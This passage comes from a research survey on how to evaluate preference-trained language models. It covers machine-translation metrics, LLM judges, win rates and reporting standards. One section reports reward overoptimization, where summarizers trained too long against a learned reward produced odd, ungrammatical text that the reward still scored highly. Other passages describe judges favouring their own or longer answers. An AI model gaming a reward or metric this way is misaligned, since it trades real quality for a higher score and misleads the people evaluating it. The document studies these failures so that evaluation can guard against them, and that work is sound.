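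The distortion also appears in human scores. In data from the 2024 WMT competition, the same rise in COMET-22 corresponded to a smaller gain in human ratings when COMET-22 had been used to choose the translations. A version of Tower that used this selection ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics that year, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues therefore warn against applying the usual conversions from metric gains to human agreement. Their warning also applies to the conversion used to infer more than 90 percent agreement from CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL.

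Indirect interference was milder. The team trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples that a metric had selected from a pool of 10 million. Each of the three metrics used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics, including BLEU, scored training on selected data above training on a random sample. The team left preference training for future work because too few human ratings exist, so it is uncertain where it would fall between these two results. Preference training shapes the model indirectly, like data selection, but it also pushes the model away from low-scoring translations.

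Researchers often try to avoid the problem by selecting outputs with one metric and grading them with others. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects with CometKiwi, grades with five other metrics, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. The organizers of the 2025 WMT competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their outputs with metrics.

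Switching to a different metric did not help much in the 2024 data. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked the COMET-tuned Tower system against the others. COMET-22, the metric used to tune Tower, scored 0.828, while XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi scored between 0.820 and 0.822. Returning to word or character overlap would have been worse, since chrF scored only 0.596.

MintAdjust, a remedy for metric interference, predicts what a translation's COMET-22 score would have been without that interference. It learns the usual relation between COMET-22 and several other metrics from a system that did not use metrics for selection, and applies it to the tuned system. In the main test, this raised accuracy over COMET-22 by only 0.0001, and by 0.007 among the strongest systems. The correction reached 0.851 when all the other metrics used references and 0.820 when none did. As in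 the 2025 results for MetricX-25, references seem to offer some protection against a system tuned to a learned metric.

### Testing CPO's defence

Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection and asked whether CPO's translations were "really better or just metric-preferred". Their first test was to rebuild the preference pairs with only one of the two metrics and train again:

| Metric that chose the pairs | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
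|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before CPO) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| KIWI-XXL | 85.87 | 93.97 | 82.59 | 88.82 |
| XCOMET | 85.43 | 94.09 | 82.33 | 89.17 |

Each metric gives a higher score to the model whose pairs it chose, but the differences are small. Between 76 and 91 percent of a metric's gain remains when the other metric chose the pairs, so the gain can't come entirely from quirks of a single metric. It could still come partly from errors the metrics share. By the formula above, 86 percent of the gain would remain if 86 percent were real and the metrics' errors were unrelated, but also if half were real and the errors had a correlation of 0.72. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET come from the same company and have similar training data, so a high correlation is plausible.

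Xu and colleagues also checked their results with BLEURT, a metric outside the COMET family, and it rose in both directions. BLEURT is less independent than it appears, because its scores for single translations have a correlation of 0.75 with COMET-22's in the data of Pombal and colleagues. But the two do not always move together. Using COMET-22 to choose the English-to-Chinese translations lowered BLEURT slightly, whereas CPO raised it by almost a point for the same language pair, which is modest evidence of a real gain. The evidence is weaker for English to Icelandic, where KIWI-XXL rose by 2.37 points and BLEURT by only 0.24.

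The third argument is that metric scores are hard to raise without real improvement in the translations. Plain DPO and fine-tuning on the preferred translations used the same data as CPO, yet both could lower scores on the metrics used to choose that data. Xu and colleagues reason that if metric bias didn't help those methods, it probably didn't help CPO either.

Their own results contradict this argument. For translation into English, fine-tuning raised the average on both metrics used for selection. Adding the fine-tuning term from CPO's loss also improved DPO, raising its KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English from 82.07 to 84.74, close to CPO's 85.74. Plain DPO's failure is therefore evidence of a problem with its loss, but only weak evidence about whether the metrics have exploitable errors, because a method that learns little from the pairs will pick up little of either the quality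 or the bias in them.

Human ratings are the strongest part of the defence, but they cover only Chinese to English. The linguists in the study by Agrawal and colleagues also rated the CPO model. It came last of the five systems for Chinese–English, with 66.0 points against 79.1 for GPT-4, and fourth for English–German, where no difference between systems was significant. In the tables of Xu and colleagues, it scored slightly higher than TowerInstruct on KIWI-XXL and XCOMET for the same Chinese–English test set, but the linguist rated it two to three points below both sizes of TowerInstruct.

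The linguists did not rate the pre-CPO version of ALMA, so their scores do not contradict the claim that CPO improved it. But the scores are evidence against the claim that the CPO model matches GPT-4, and they suggest that the metrics ranked it too high relative to other systems.

### When metrics disagreed after preference training

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* repeats the CPO experiment with different sets of candidate translations. Every run below uses preference pairs selected with XCOMET, and the scores are averages for translation from English.

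| Candidates for the pairs | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before CPO) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| ALMA, GPT-4 and human reference | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| ALMA and GPT-4 | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| ALMA and human reference | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 |
| All three, human reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| All three, GPT-4 always preferred | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 |
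| 50 translations by ALMA, with tuned pairs | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

CPO does not seem to lower overlap by teaching the model to avoid human translations, although removing the human references did turn the fall in chrF into a rise. The largest fall by far came when the human reference was always the preferred translation, and the learned metrics fell then too. When GPT-4's translation was always preferred, human references could appear only as the rejected translation, yet chrF rose slightly.

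The human references seem to have lowered chrF mainly when they were used as the preferred texts. The run without GPT-4 fits this reading, because XCOMET had scored ALMA's translation above the reference on only 35 percent of sentences translated out of English, so the reference was the preferred text in most pairs. A likely mechanism is the over-rejection that the X-ALMA paper describes, since training here lowers the probability of the model's own translation.

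The learned metrics are harder to interpret. Without human references, CPO kept its chrF score but lost about two thirds of its gain on CometKiwi. Either the references had taught the model something useful, or they had helped it pick up errors in the metrics. The run with 50 translations by ALMA itself is more reassuring, because both learned metrics rose about as much as in the original setup and chrF fell by only 0.4. But the study has no human ratings, so it can't show which of these models translates best.

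Agrawal and colleagues found a similar split when they trained TowerInstruct-7B, another translation model, with CPO. Training on the preference pairs that Xu and colleagues had built lowered its chrF out of English from 52.3 to 49.9 but raised its COMET from 84.3 to 84.9. Training instead on new pairs from six translation systems, with no human references among the candidates, raised chrF to 53.0 and COMET to 85.1. COMET could therefore improve without a loss of overlap with the references.

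They attribute the loss to length. The preferred translations in the original pairs, about 45 percent of which GPT-4 had written, were longer on average than the rejected ones, and the trained model's output became significantly longer. This helps answer whether longer output contributed to the fall in overlap, which the original CPO tables left open. But GPT-4's style is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the other study, removing GPT-4 from the candidates made the fall in chrF larger.

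The metrics also disagreed about plain DPO trained on the new pairs. Training lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected translations, and chrF for translation out of English fell to 49.9. Yet MetricX, which counts errors, so lower is better, improved from 1.78 to 1.44, the best result of any seven-billion-parameter version trained on these pairs. On COMET, the same model scored below the CPO version. A developer who looked only at MetricX would have chosen plain DPO, despite a chrF score low enough to reject it.

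### Pushing a learned reward too far

OpenAI's Reddit project shows what can happen when a model is trained for too long against a learned score. The project's reward model is a reference-free metric, since it scores a summary using only the post. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an early version of it, each with a weaker penalty than the last for drifting from the starting model. Labelers then compared the summaries with the posters' own.

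At first, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. With further training, the reward model predicted still better summaries, but the labelers' actual preference levelled off and then fell. With the most training, the reward was anti-correlated with human preference, and the summaries it scored highest were worse than those from lighter training. Some had become strings of odd, ungrammatical phrases.

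ROUGE was no safer as a target than the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by the reward model, and the peak was much lower. A learned metric can therefore guide moderate training better than ROUGE and still fail when a model is optimized heavily against it.

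CPO was probably on the early part of such a curve, where quality still rises with the metric, because its training was short and changed few weights. That would fit the higher human ratings for Chinese to English, but it would not justify training longer whenever the metric keeps rising. Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires human ratings at several stages of training, and Xu and colleagues collected ratings for only one model.

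### Two general objections

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that these metrics should not measure progress at all. Any metric M that reads only the input x and the output y implies its own ideal answer:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

A metric that uses no reference can be turned into a translation or summarization model by searching for the output it scores highest. Using the metric to evaluate another system therefore means judging one model by another. A developer can search for high-scoring outputs at test time, and the metric favours systems similar to the model it implies. It can also give low scores to outputs that are better than the one it scores highest, including outputs written by people. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not as a score to maximize.

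The third problem is that these metrics may be biased against human writing, which would weaken the evidence that human references are poor. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's translations into English above the human text on 73 percent of FLORES-200 sentences, and such a bias could account for part of that margin. The 2023 English–German data gives some reason to suspect one. Annotators ranked the human reference first, but in the tables of Xu and colleagues, XCOMET gave it 88.9 and the CPO model 89.8. KIWI-XXL put the reference slightly ahead. The annotators did not score the CPO model, so their ranking does not strictly conflict with XCOMET's scores.

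One could reply that a reference also implies an ideal answer, a copy of itself, and that people often rate the reference below a system's output. A network trained on thousands of ratings may imply a better ideal than a translation written by one hurried translator. MetricX-25 performed almost equally well with and without references on ordinary systems, which supports this reply. But it was less accurate without a reference on systems tuned to metrics, which supports Deutsch and colleagues.

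The other objection is that the networks may learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found that metrics for summaries and dialogue may rely on simple features such as length, fluency as measured by a language model, and word overlap with the source. For example, summaries that copy from the article tend to be faithful, so a metric can match many human ratings by rewarding copying. It will then wrongly score a system that copies above one that paraphrases accurately. The metrics in their study made many errors when ranking the strongest summarizers of the time, which rephrased more.

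Durmus and colleagues also designed a metric to ignore such a feature, and its rankings of strong systems improved. This fix requires knowing the feature in advance, and preference training may lead a model to exploit a different one. A simpler precaution is to compare the metric with a baseline that uses only the suspected feature, such as length. The 2025 WMT task made this kind of comparison for translation with an output-only control, which revealed CometKiwi's weakness.

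References are also becoming less independent of reference-free metrics. When these metrics are used to select the references, as *In the Blind* did to build substitutes for the 2026 WMT data, reference-based scores inherit some of the metrics' errors.

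## What do win rates and language-model judges show?

A win rate measures how often one judge prefers a model's answers to those of one opponent, and changing the opponent or the judge can move it by tens of percentage points. On ordinary requests, good language-model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. But these judges tend to favour long answers, and preference training often makes answers longer. Giving judges a correct reference answer makes them more reliable, mainly on questions that have right and wrong answers.

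### The reference as an opponent

Developers use win rates mostly for open-ended requests, where no single text could serve as the model answer. A judge sees two answers to the same request, one from the model under test and one from a fixed opponent, and picks the better one. With ties counted as half, the win rate over n requests is

$$W = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

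A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%. Some benchmarks calculate the win rate from the judge's probabilities instead of its choices. One of these is AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests. Its win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

Win rates often measure how frequently a judge prefers the model's output to the reference text. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model-written summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. Their DPO model won 61 percent of the time, and a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, won 57 percent. For dialogue, they compared the DPO model's responses with the preferred answer in each test pair, and it won slightly more often than it lost.

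A weak opponent does less harm to a win rate than a weak reference does to BLEU, because with a fair judge the win rate never falls as the model improves. But the win rate can be high from the start, especially when the opponent's answers come from the dispreferred data.

Suppose a model writes two answers to a request, and a consistent judge labels one preferred and the other dispreferred. A third answer from the same model is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three. Without any further training, the model therefore has a win rate of 67 percent against dispreferred answers and 33 percent against preferred ones. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, one language model wrote both answers in each pair, so winning half the time against the preferred answers requires better answers than that model typically writes.

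### Saturation and the choice of opponent

The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of winning as σ, the logistic function, of the difference in quality, so it shows how a language model's win rate changes as the model improves. In this invented example, the weakest opponent has a quality of 0 and could be a set of dispreferred answers.

| Model's quality | Opponent at 0 | Opponent at 2 | Opponent at 4 |
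|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Quality rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Against the weakest opponent, the gains in win rate shrink from 15 points to 7 and then to 3, while against the strongest they grow from 7 to 15 to 23. A paper that tests a model of quality 2 against the weakest opponent would report a win rate of 88 percent, while one that tests a better model, of quality 3, against the strongest would report 27 percent. A reader could not tell from these two numbers which model is better.

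Detecting a small improvement also takes more data when the win rate is high. The number of requests required is proportional to 1/(w(1 − w)), where w is the win rate as a fraction, so it is about five times as large at 95 percent as at 50 percent.

In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 won 95.3 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, according to the project's documentation, *alpaca eval*. That left little room for better models to score higher. The second version used GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge, and GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6 percent. Some of that drop may be due to the change of judge rather than the change of opponent. The public leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the vendor Klu.

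*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) measured how much the choice of opponent matters when a benchmark ranks many models by comparing each with the same opponent. A bad choice lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30, an effect comparable to that of the choice of judge. The paper advises against using a fixed opponent when there are three models or fewer, or when a natural baseline exists. For preference training, the starting model is a natural baseline.

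The choice of opponent can also change how models rank, which the table above doesn't account for. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single quality scale fits such preferences, so the paper proposes a tournament in which every model is compared with every other. The DPO results do fit a single scale, because win rates of 61 percent for DPO and 57 percent for PPO against the same summaries imply that DPO should beat PPO about 54 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54 percent of the time in a direct comparison, though with slightly different sampling settings.

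### How often judges agree with people

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human volunteers. Both judged three kinds of summary against those of the PPO model at its best setting. GPT-4 was given two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the other also asked for conciseness. The first three rows give the win rate of the summaries named at the top of each column.

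| | DPO | Fine-tuning only | PPO, sampled more randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |
| Number of human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for human judges. But whether DPO beat PPO depended on the prompt given to GPT-4. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO lost to PPO.

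The middle column is the most relevant here because the PPO model started from the fine-tuned model. People preferred the preference-trained summaries 57 percent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 68 or 73 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. A before-and-after win rate from a language model can therefore correctly show that training helped but greatly overstate how often people prefer the result, here by 11 to 16 percentage points.

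The 85 percent agreement in the last column is less impressive than it looks. Both GPT-4 and the volunteers rejected nearly all of the randomly sampled summaries, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent of them by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It is about 0.40 for the randomly sampled summaries and about 0.33 for the DPO summaries, where agreement is only 67 percent.

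In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested judges on a wider range of requests. Four annotators compared each of 1,752 pairs of answers in eleven categories, from brainstorming to reasoning about tables of numbers. The team measured how often a judge matched the most common choice among three of the four annotators.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2% |
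| GPT-4 | 59.4% |
| ROUGE against a human-written answer | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2% |
| The fourth annotator | 67.0% |

The best judge came within a point of a human annotator, but that is partly because the annotators often disagreed. GPT-4, the judge in many earlier studies, did slightly worse than ROUGE with a human-written reference.

Evidence is mixed on whether language-model judges grade expert work as human experts do. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a Chinese finance benchmark whose criteria refer to a reference answer, three finance professionals checked a tenth of the judgments in 21 tasks. The paper reports κ between 0.64 and 0.84 and concludes that the judges can replicate expert audits. However, it describes these values as averages over pairs of experts, so they may partly measure how well the experts agreed with each other. By contrast,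 *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grades in Polish procurement law diverged substantially from the examining committee's.

Agreement with a single human label can also be the wrong test of a language-model judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines ratings on which people disagree for good reasons, such as an ambiguous criterion. On such ratings, judges chosen for their agreement with one combined label performed as much as 34 percent worse than judges chosen by other methods.

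### Length, style and related models

Length is the best-measured bias. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones.

| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

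One sentence in the prompt moved the ordinary win rate by more than 40 points. To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first two terms, θ_m and θ_b, are the general strengths of the model and the opponent. The next term depends on the difference between the lengths of their answers, ℓ_m and ℓ_b, divided by its standard deviation s. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for the difficulty γ_x of request x. The fit determines φ and ψ. As in OpenAI's Reddit study, setting the length term to zero gives the win rate expected for answers of equal length.

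The correction raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-based ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4's answers were a third shorter than the opponent's, and its win rate rose from 23.6 to 38.1 percent. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Part of their apparent lead had probably come from longer answers.

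However, the formula treats padding and useful detail alike. If preference training makes answers longer by adding information the user needs, the correction removes some of the real gain. People's taste for length also varies. Chang and colleagues found that picking the longer answer matches users' votes on Chatbot Arena 65 percent of the time. It matched the HREF annotators' choices only 43 percent of the time, on a sample that Lyu and colleagues had deliberately balanced between answers longer and shorter than the opponent's.

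Style matters most when a model's answer is compared with a human-written one. All four judges in HREF strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges favor the style of model-written text and overlook qualities such as correctness, but they did not ask people to make the same comparison, so some of the preference may be deserved. Still, a high win rate over human references could reflect a bias that benefits the starting model just as much.

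Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that models were more likely to accept an incorrect answer when they had written it themselves. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. Such bias adds to the risk of metric interference whenever the judge also labelled the preference-training pairs or wrote the preferred answers.

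The bias is not always large. In HREF's ranking of 37 models, Llama-3.1-70B was both the main judge and the top model, with a win rate of 49.8 percent. But Mistral Large, just behind at 47.6 percent, beat it on brainstorming, writing, rewriting, summarizing and combining documents, where taste should matter most. *ProfBench* (2025) has judges check answers against criteria written by professionals, and reports a bias of at most 1 percent across models from three providers.

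A more general correction uses the judge's error rates. Suppose people prefer the trained model's answer half the time. If the judge agrees in 90 percent of those cases, but also picks the trained model in 30 percent of the others, it reports a win rate of 60 percent. With a for the 90 percent and b for the 30 percent, the true rate is

$$W_{true} = \frac{W_{judge} - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.9 - 0.3} = 0.5$$

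*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. This matters after preference training because error rates measured on the starting model's answers may not hold for the trained model's answers, which may be longer or more polished.

### Giving the judge a correct reference

A judge can also read a reference before comparing two answers. In HREF, this raised GPT-4's agreement with people by 3.2 points, to 62.6 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.7 points, to 67.9 percent. The smallest judge got worse. The effect on Llama-3.1-70B depended strongly on the category:

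| Category | Without human answer | With human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Writing a text | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Summarizing | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Most of the large gains are in categories with checkable answers. The exceptions are writing, where GPT-4 Turbo got slightly worse with the reference, and fact checking, where both GPT-4 judges improved. Human-written references helped the judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's references did. ROUGE did better with GPT-4 Turbo's references, probably because models write more like each other than like people.

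Krumdick and colleagues looked only at correctness. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench references, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One reference gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. Human graders then marked 1,200 answers by six models, and the team compared the human verdicts with those of language-model judges. The table gives κ for GPT-4o when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

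| Reference | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o judged answers well only on questions it could answer itself. Its own answer improved its judgments when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong, a pattern that *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also reports. A reference could make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers, Qwen2.5-7B with human references reached a κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o without references reached 0.47.

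Some of this agreement was built in, because the human graders had the same references and were told to treat them as correct. But that can't be the whole explanation. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges agreed with the human graders almost as well when they used its answers as references (κ of 0.61) as when they used the human ones (0.69), while judging without a reference gave 0.46. Apparently, a reference's correctness matters more than whether a human wrote it.

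### Giving the judge a flawed reference

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges human-written references with subtle, deliberate errors. On the same questions, κ fell to 0.21, far below the result without a reference, because the judges used the faulty references to reject correct answers. Reference answers to unrelated questions did not cause such a drop, with κ at 0.50.

In other experiments, judges did the opposite and ignored the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by them, so an answer that matched the wrong reference counted as correct. The table gives judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random term of the same type.

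| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most judges often relied on their own knowledge rather than the reference. The drop was usually smaller when the wrong reference was plausible or when the facts in question change quickly. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

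Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, and it is one if the reference contains newer facts than the judge knows. But if the reference is wrong, ignoring it protects the evaluation, and GPT-5's tendency to follow the reference would be the greater danger. The two studies are consistent if judges reject only the errors they can recognize. A flawed reference would then do the most damage on hard questions, where the judge most needs a reference.

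### A model before and after DPO

HREF ranks the open model Tulu 3 70B both after fine-tuning and after DPO. HREF measures all win rates against Llama-3.1-405B, but it chooses the winner differently depending on the category. For open questions and fact checking, the winner is the answer whose numerical representation is closer to that of a human-written answer.

| Category | Method | Before DPO | After DPO |
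|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Judge alone | 2.8% | 51.3% |
| Summarizing | Judge alone | 4.0% | 27.7% |
| Writing a text | Judge with human answer | 13.0% | 46.1% |
| Questions about a given text | Judge with human answer | 37.6% | 35.9% |
| Reasoning about numbers | Judge with human answer | 60.4% | 25.4% |
| Open questions | Similarity to human answer | 95.1% | 56.9% |
| Fact checking | Similarity to human answer | 35.3% | 43.2% |
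| All eleven categories | – | 23.6% | 42.8% |

The overall win rate nearly doubled, but it fell by at least 35 points in two categories that use a human answer. The drop on open questions resembles the fall in BLEU after CPO, and the similarity score is a doubtful measure of quality there. By that score, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, a weak early model, won 90.2 percent of the time, more than Llama-3.1-70B.

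The results for reasoning about numbers have a similar problem, even though a judge chose the winner. Dolly, another weak early model, scored 39.6 percent in this category, while Mistral Large scored 26.0 percent. Dolly is unlikely to be better at reasoning, so the judge may have favoured short answers that looked like the human ones.

Length could explain both drops if DPO made Tulu's answers longer, although HREF does not report their lengths. If so, the lower score on open questions may be partly fair, because picking the shorter answer matched the annotators on 61.6 percent of these questions, more often than Llama-3.1-70B did as a judge.

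## How should an improvement from preference training be reported?

Readers of a paper on preference training need to know whether the model's answers got better or only became more similar, or less similar, to the references. A useful report therefore states where the references and the training answers came from. It also bases the claim of improvement on a blind human comparison, with automatic scores as supporting evidence.

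### Current practice

Few papers do this. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95 percent used automatic metrics, and 81.5 percent of the translation papers used BLEU. The share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent, while the share with language-model judges rose from under 1 percent to 46 percent. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked a language-model judge against human judgments. Yang and colleagues also read 50 papers by hand and found that only 21 to 36 percent of the metrics were accompanied by a statement of the quality they were supposed to measure.

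Reports of human evaluations often lack basic details too. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on longer generated texts, excluding translation, for 20 details such as the instructions given to raters. The median paper included seven. Fifteen percent of papers omitted the sample size, and 23 percent omitted the number of raters. Only 9 percent gave any statistical measure of uncertainty, and none had calculated in advance how many samples it needed.

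Recent papers still present word overlap as evidence that preference training worked. In the abstract of their chatbot study, Yu and colleagues cite BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity as signs of effective learning, even though ROUGE fell and the other two hardly changed.

*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) supports preference training with gains over a fine-tuned model in BLEU, ROUGE-L and several other measures. Overlap with a reference text is more informative for manuscript translation than for open conversation, because the meaning is fixed. But the scores could rise without the translations improving if the test references resembled the preferred answers.

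*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with preferred and dispreferred replies. Zhu and colleagues suspected that some of the original test references were unreasonable, so they had ChatGPT rewrite them. ChatGPT scored 68.6 on BLEU, while no other system in their main results exceeded 35.5. Fine-tuning on the original data gave a BLEU of 16.3, and fine-tuning on a version with added ChatGPT answers gave 34.1. A separate reward model also preferred the second model, so its answers may well have been better, but some of the rise in BLEU probably came from imitating ChatGPT. Readers can suspect this only because Zhu and colleagues disclosed that ChatGPT rewrote the references.

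### A procedure

The following steps address the problems that the earlier experiments revealed.

1. State who or what wrote the test references, the preferred answers and the dispreferred answers, and whether any test items also appear in training. Give the shares for preferred and dispreferred answers separately, because resemblance to one side can raise a score and resemblance to the other can lower it. The CPO paper gives only one set of shares, so readers have to work out which side it describes.

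2. Ask the human raters to score the references as if they came from another system. If the references rank below both versions of the model, moving closer to them is not a sign of quality. Adding a reference to a comparison of two outputs increases the number of texts to rate by half.

3. Print a reference-based score next to a reference-free one, as Kim and colleagues recommend, for the starting model, the trained model and a control fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone. The control separates the effect of new training texts from the effect of the preference method. Include the software version and settings, because "BLEU score" can refer to several incompatible calculations, as *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) points out.

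4. Grade with at least one metric that had no role in choosing the training pairs, and preferably one with a different design and different training data. A closely related metric may share the errors that training has taught the model.

5. Report the average length of the references and of both models' outputs. Extra words can lower BLEU, raise ROUGE recall and win over a judge, all without a change in quality. Where the main result is a win rate, print it with and without a correction for length, since some of the added text may be useful.

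6. Run a blind human comparison between the trained model and its starting model on randomly chosen test items. Give the number of items and raters, how often the raters agreed, and the wins, losses and ties as separate figures. Include an interval for the result.

The interval takes one line to calculate. If the trained model wins a share w of n comparisons and loses a share l, and ties count as half, its win rate W and the standard error SE are:

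$$W = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - l}{2}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

The 95 percent interval is W plus or minus 1.96 times SE. The median sample size in the survey by Mei and colleagues was 170. With 170 comparisons and 40 percent ties, the interval extends about six percentage points on either side. A study of that size would fail to distinguish a true win rate of 55 percent from 50 percent more than half the time. Detecting the difference 80 percent of the time would take about 460 comparisons.

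### Reading the score and the human result together

The table covers the four combinations in which a reference-based score and human preference each go up or down. A change counts as "up" or "down" only if it is larger than its uncertainty.

| Reference-based score | Human preference | What the pattern supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model improved on the tested inputs | Whether the references share a source with the preferred answers, which would inflate the gain in score |
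| Down | Up | The model improved while moving away from the references' wording or length | Ratings of the references, output length, and a learned metric that uses the same references |
| Up | Down | The model imitates the references or exploits the metric without giving better answers | Test items in the training data, and habits the outputs share with the references |
| Down | Down | Training damaged the model | Empty, repetitive or wrong-language outputs, and whether the preferred answers became less likely |

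CPO's Chinese-to-English results fit the second row, as do OpenAI's Reddit summaries when the models always output the most likely next word. On the hardest sentences in the word-alignment study, both BLEU and human preference rose, which fits the first row.

Without human ratings, a falling score could fit either the second or the fourth row of the table. If the human result is too uncertain to be called up or down, the study needs more comparisons before anyone can use the table.

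### How large a gain has to be

Scores on different metrics have different scales, so a gain of one point can be large on one and trivial on another. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, put them on a common scale using human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often people preferred the system that the metric preferred. They then fitted a curve to the results:

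$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

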